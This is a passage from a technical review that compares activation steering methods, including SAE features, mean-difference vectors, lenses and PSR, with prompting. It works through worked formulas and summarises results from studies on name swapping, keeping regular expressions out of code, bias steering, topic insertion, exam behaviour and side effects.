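Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe prompts and vectors as two ways of changing the same quantity, the model's belief that a concept applies. In their account, a steering vector changes the prior, which is the belief the model starts with, and examples in the prompt add evidence. The two effects add up in the logarithm of the odds:

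log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the model's initial leaning. The constants a and γ set how much steering and examples count, respectively, and α makes each additional example count for less.

For instance, if a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model without steering needs 36 examples before the log odds reach zero, where it is as likely to show the behavior as not. It needs 16 with m = 1 and 4 with m = 2.

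In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B received up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, answering yes-or-no questions, and mean-difference vectors were added to its activations at various strengths. A formula was fitted to the results at some of these strengths, and its predictions for the others had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

This account is sometimes useful for comparing the two methods, but it doesn't imply that prompting is better. If anything, it implies that they are interchangeable, since more steering can make up for fewer examples. The prompts were also lists of examples rather than instructions like AxBench's, and the model only had to answer yes or no, so relevance and fluency didn't matter.

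The formula's limits suggest two possible reasons why prompting scores higher. The formula holds only for moderate steering strengths. If a concept needs a stronger push, steering may fail where a prompt would still work. The formula also treats steering as the same shift for every input, which suits a yes-or-no question better than a long reply where the concept belongs in only some sentences.

### Reasons that apply only to SAE features

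None of these explanations depends on whether a direction comes from averages, from training or from a dictionary.

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, SAE features trail prompting by 0.884. The constant vector that Heyman and Vandeputte trained by imitation enters the model in the same way at the same layer, but trails by only 0.172. The general explanations therefore account directly for only about a fifth of the SAE's gap. The rest comes from the direction itself, because the feature has little effect on the output, has an effect that doesn't match its label, or reduces relevance and fluency too much for the amount of concept it adds.

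The general explanations may matter more at layer 31, where even RePS closed only about half of the gap.

The division is imperfect because training can compensate for some of the general problems. A vector trained on replies that combine a concept with an unrelated request can learn a direction that suits this task, whereas an SAE feature has had no such training. Learning a token-specific strength for a fixed decoder direction would help separate the two kinds of problem. If the feature then steered well, its direction would have been adequate, and the earlier failure would have come from the constant strength. Heyman and Vandeputte always trained the direction and the strengths together.

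## Comparisons on other tasks, including some that SAE features win

AxBench tests whether a model can fit an unrelated concept into its answer. In 2024, SAE features did better on two narrower jobs: changing which name a model predicts next, and stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Later tests that also measured the damage to a model's other abilities mostly favored prompting. (The studies of personality, exact words and truthfulness described earlier compared vectors with prompts but left out SAE features.)

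### Swapping one name for another

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) tested whether editing SAE features could make the model behave as if the sentence had named someone else.

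He compared them with features built from labelled prompts. The activations in this task depend mainly on who the indirect object is, who the subject is, and which name comes first. The supervised feature for Mary is

v_Mary = (average activation when the indirect object is Mary) − (average over all prompts)

which is a mean-difference vector. To replace Mary with Mike, one computes

h − v_Mary + v_Mike

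Suppose the average activation is (7, 2) for Mary, (4, 5) for Mike and (4, 2) over all prompts. Then v_Mary is (3, 0) and v_Mike is (0, 3), so the edit changes an activation of (8, 3) to (5, 6).

For the SAE edit, Makelov also ran the model on the sentence with Mike's name, then searched for the exchange of features that brought the original activation closest to the one from that sentence. Each edit could exchange only two features, which gave it about as much freedom as the supervised edit. An edit counted as accurate if the model's prediction matched the one it made with the activations from the Mike sentence.

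TopK SAEs almost matched the supervised features, and both TopK and gated SAEs generally beat the original ReLU design. This is one of the best results for SAE features against mean differences, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Makelov trained the SAEs on 20,000 prompts for this one task, where little varies besides the names and their order, whereas Google trained the SAEs used in AxBench on general text.

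The search also had the activations from the Mike sentence as a target, and it could pick different features for each prompt. Someone who wants a model to mention a bridge in every answer has no such target. The edits worked noticeably less well when they used the features that best tracked each name instead. AxBench showed the same gap between detecting a concept and changing the output. The model also had to predict only one word, so the task didn't test whether the edits would degrade longer text.

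### Keeping regular expressions out of code

The other success came from a practical problem. Benchify, a software company, was using language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to find bugs. The tests were not supposed to contain regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text), but the models kept writing them. In *SIEVE*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) found SAE features that respond to regular expressions and used them to steer a model away from such code. This worked better than prompting or steering with probes trained on labelled examples. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks thought that, if the result was right, this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem someone had encountered in practice.

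The task suits a feature because the intervention can stay off for most tokens. Clamping the feature to zero changes h to h − f·d where the feature is active and leaves other tokens unchanged. In the two-number stream, suppose a regular-expression feature has a constant of −3 and points along (1, 0) in both its encoder and its decoder. Its activation is 3 at (6, 3), so the edit moves that state to (3, 3). It is inactive at (2, 5), so that state stays the same. Subtracting 3 from the first number at every token would also move the second state to (−1, 5), even though the feature is inactive there.

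AxBench requires inserting an absent concept, which this can't do, and suppression is probably easier in other ways too. A programmer can write most tests without regular expressions, so the steered model has many acceptable alternatives, while AxBench requires one particular concept. Regular expressions are also a narrow category with distinctive symbols, so a few features can plausibly cover them.

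None of this is unique to SAEs, since a probe could also switch a steering vector on and off. Marks guessed that someone skilled at generating training data could have built probes that beat the features. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their data.

Marks was more surprised by the win over prompting. The instructions were apparently so long that the model couldn't follow them all, and changing them to stop it from using regular expressions made it break other rules. He expected larger models to solve this problem. Models follow long instructions much better now than in 2024, so the advantage over prompting may have disappeared.

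The study also did not test a simple alternative, which is to check replies for regular expressions and regenerate any that contain them. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of its replies, this takes 1.11 attempts on average. With 20 such rules, only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of replies would pass, and the average would rise to 8.2 attempts. But the company had only one troublesome rule. Karvonen called the alternative a strong baseline that the team had not considered, and expected it to do well. At the time, Benchify had not put the SAE method into production.

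Another 2024 attempt at suppression, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, found that two features could replace a vector that controls refusal, though its researchers doubted how robust this was. A similar replacement worked less well for sycophancy.

### Social bias and political opinions

Anthropic ran a larger test of whether features have precise effects. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, varying the steering factor from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply.

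The same range of strengths was safe for all 29 features, but "safe" here means only that the model could still answer multiple-choice questions. Later studies looked for strengths at which steering succeeded, and that range varied a lot.

Many features moved the model's answers in the expected direction. Raising the factor from −5 to 5 for a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Amplifying a feature that responded to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Even when a label correctly names a feature's topic, users evidently can't predict from it which way the feature will push the answers or what else it will change.

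Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, gave better results, tending to lower bias scores in all nine categories within the safe range. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias questions. It lowered the overall bias score by only about 3%.

These off-target effects are not clear evidence against SAEs. In the texts a model learns from, people who oppose abortion may also be more likely to oppose immigration, so any method that evokes one opinion could evoke the other. In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that prompts were about as sensitive and specific as features on these two topics. The researchers did not test mean-difference vectors.

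### Simple topics

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared more methods on a task closer to AxBench's. They steered four models towards ten words or names, such as "coffee", "chess" and "San Francisco". The models continued 210 openings that could lead to almost any topic, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". Each 30-token continuation counted as a success if it contained the target, and a language model rated its coherence.

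Prompting gave the best combination of success and coherence, though it couldn't be used on GPT-2 small, which isn't trained to follow instructions. The best alternatives were generally the logit lens and a variant called the tuned lens. Arad and colleagues use the logit lens to read which tokens a feature promotes, but it can also work in reverse. To steer towards "coffee", one raises the score that the lens gives that token and converts the result back into an activation. Both lenses succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time while keeping coherence close to normal. SAE features, mean-difference vectors and probes did considerably worse and needed larger changes to the activations.

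Bhalla and colleagues mostly blame the SAE's labels. One feature labelled as references to coffee also responded to beans, so steering with it only sometimes produced text about coffee. The team also steered without adding back the SAE's reconstruction error. Mean-difference vectors and probes instead picked up accidental patterns in their training texts.

The lenses have an advantage on this test because it checks for an exact word and they are designed to make a particular token more likely. That advantage disappears with broader targets. For example, steering with the logit lens failed to make a model write in French, whereas prompting did this well.

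SAE features pointed roughly the same way as mean-difference vectors and probes, but almost at right angles to the lens directions, even when all of the methods succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the lenses capture what the model is about to output, while the other methods capture more of what it has already processed.

### Behavior during an exam

Steering can look better or worse depending on whether a test measures the task the model was supposed to be doing. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) asked two Llama models 171 MMLU questions while steering them towards 14 behaviors, such as humor, empathy and concise writing. They used Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that generates examples with and without a behavior, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature. GPT-4o mini rated behavior and coherence out of 5.

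| | No steering | Prompting | SAE features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: behavior | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B: behavior | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

SAE features changed behavior more than prompting did on both models, but they lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the smaller model and 13 on the larger one. When Auto Steer made the 8B model more "educational", accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the same as guessing on four-choice questions. Some of these losses may have come from formatting errors, since a reply without a properly marked answer counted as wrong.

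Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. It did best on accuracy, but it raised the 70B model's average behavior score by only 0.02, and a prompt that changes so little can't reduce accuracy much. The increase was small partly because exam answers already sound professional and analytical without steering, which leaves little to improve for several of the 14 behaviors. The study reports only one Auto Steer setting for each behavior, and a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy. It did not include a mean-difference vector, although Auto Steer's own examples would have been enough to compute one.

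Steering for safety can also reduce a model's other abilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but reduced its general capabilities.

### Side effects of 23 methods

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 23 methods, including SAE features, mean-difference vectors and prompting, and uses AxBench's concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

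Its procedure differs from AxBench's in two ways that affect how DiffMean compares with the SAE. First, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the training texts in matched pairs that answer the same instruction with and without the concept. This removes the main weakness of DiffMean's data in AxBench. Second, the researchers chose one steering factor per method rather than a separate one for each concept.

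The table shows how much some of the methods improved on the unsteered model for 50 concepts from ordinary text and requests in English. PSR is Heyman and Vandeputte's method that adjusts the steering strength for each token, applied here at all layers. The random direction is a mean difference computed after shuffling the labels.

| Method | 2B: concept | 2B: overall | 9B: concept | 9B: overall |
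|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR | 1.312 | 0.947 | 1.410 | 1.180 |
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.844 | 1.084 | 1.028 |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.633 | 1.387 | 0.879 |
| DiffMean | 0.314 | 0.219 | 0.457 | 0.346 |
| SAE | 0.158 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.079 |
| SAE-A | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.190 | 0.068 |
| Random direction | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.034 | 0.027 |

DiffMean led the SAE overall by 0.146 on the smaller model and 0.267 on the larger one, compared with 0.027 and 0.131 at the same layer in AxBench. If scores vary between concepts as much as in *Beyond Steering Vector*, the leads of 0.146 and 0.267 are about three and more than five standard errors, respectively. By the same estimate, the SAE's lead over a random direction is less than two standard errors on both models.

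The matched texts probably helped DiffMean. Using a single factor may have hurt the SAE, since features differ in the strength they need. The results don't separate these two causes.

DiffMean's lead may also depend on having enough examples. In a separate test with 24 labelled texts per concept instead of 144, DiffMean and the SAE each gained 0.027 on the 2B model, though DiffMean still led on the 9B model, by 0.209 to 0.071. The SAE uses no examples, yet its gain on the 2B model was also lower than in the main test, so the different concepts and sampling method must explain part of the change.

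To measure side effects, the researchers tracked relevance, fluency and nine other scores. These cover knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, checkable instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, resistance to jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests. For each score, they computed

d = (score without steering − score with steering) / (range of the score)

with the sign reversed where a lower score is better, and averaged the eleven values. A result of 0.10 means that steering cost the model an average of 10% of each scale. PSR raised the concept rating by 1.2 to 1.3 points at a cost of 0.11 to 0.12.

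No activation method, at any strength tested, both expressed the concept more than prompting did and had a smaller average side effect. The researchers repeated the comparison with a million random weightings of the eleven scores. This result held more than 99.8% of the time when the weights were drawn uniformly. When a few scores received most of the weight, it held 89% of the time on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model.

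Although prompting is unbeaten in this sense, PSR expressed the concept more strongly, so someone who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce might accept PSR's side effects.

In the English test, SAE features on the 9B model gained 0.20 points for the concept but lost 0.30 for relevance and 0.23 for fluency. They lost about 2.7 points for every point gained, compared with 1.1 for DiffMean and 0.07 for prompting. When the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, prompting kept at least 95% of the overall gain it had in English. DiffMean kept 46% on the smaller model and 88% on the larger one. The SAE's gains in English were too small to calculate a meaningful percentage.

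The suite tests only insertion, so it gives no reason to doubt that features can suppress a narrow habit. Here are the comparisons by task:

| Study | Task | Direction of change | SAE features compared with | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makelov | Changing a name in GPT-2 small's activations | Suppress one name, insert another | Supervised mean-difference features | Supervised features, by a small margin |
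| Karvonen and colleagues | Keeping regular expressions out of code | Suppress | Prompting, probes | SAE features |
| Anthropic | Shifting social bias and political opinions | Both | Prompting, in a preliminary test | No clear winner |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Mentioning a simple topic | Insert | Prompting, lenses, mean-difference vectors, probes, ReFT-r1 | Prompting |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Changing behavior during an exam | Insert | Prompting | SAE features on behavior, prompting on accuracy and coherence |
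| *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | Adding a concept with few side effects | Insert | Prompting, DiffMean and 19 other methods | Prompting on the overall trade-off, PSR on concept strength |
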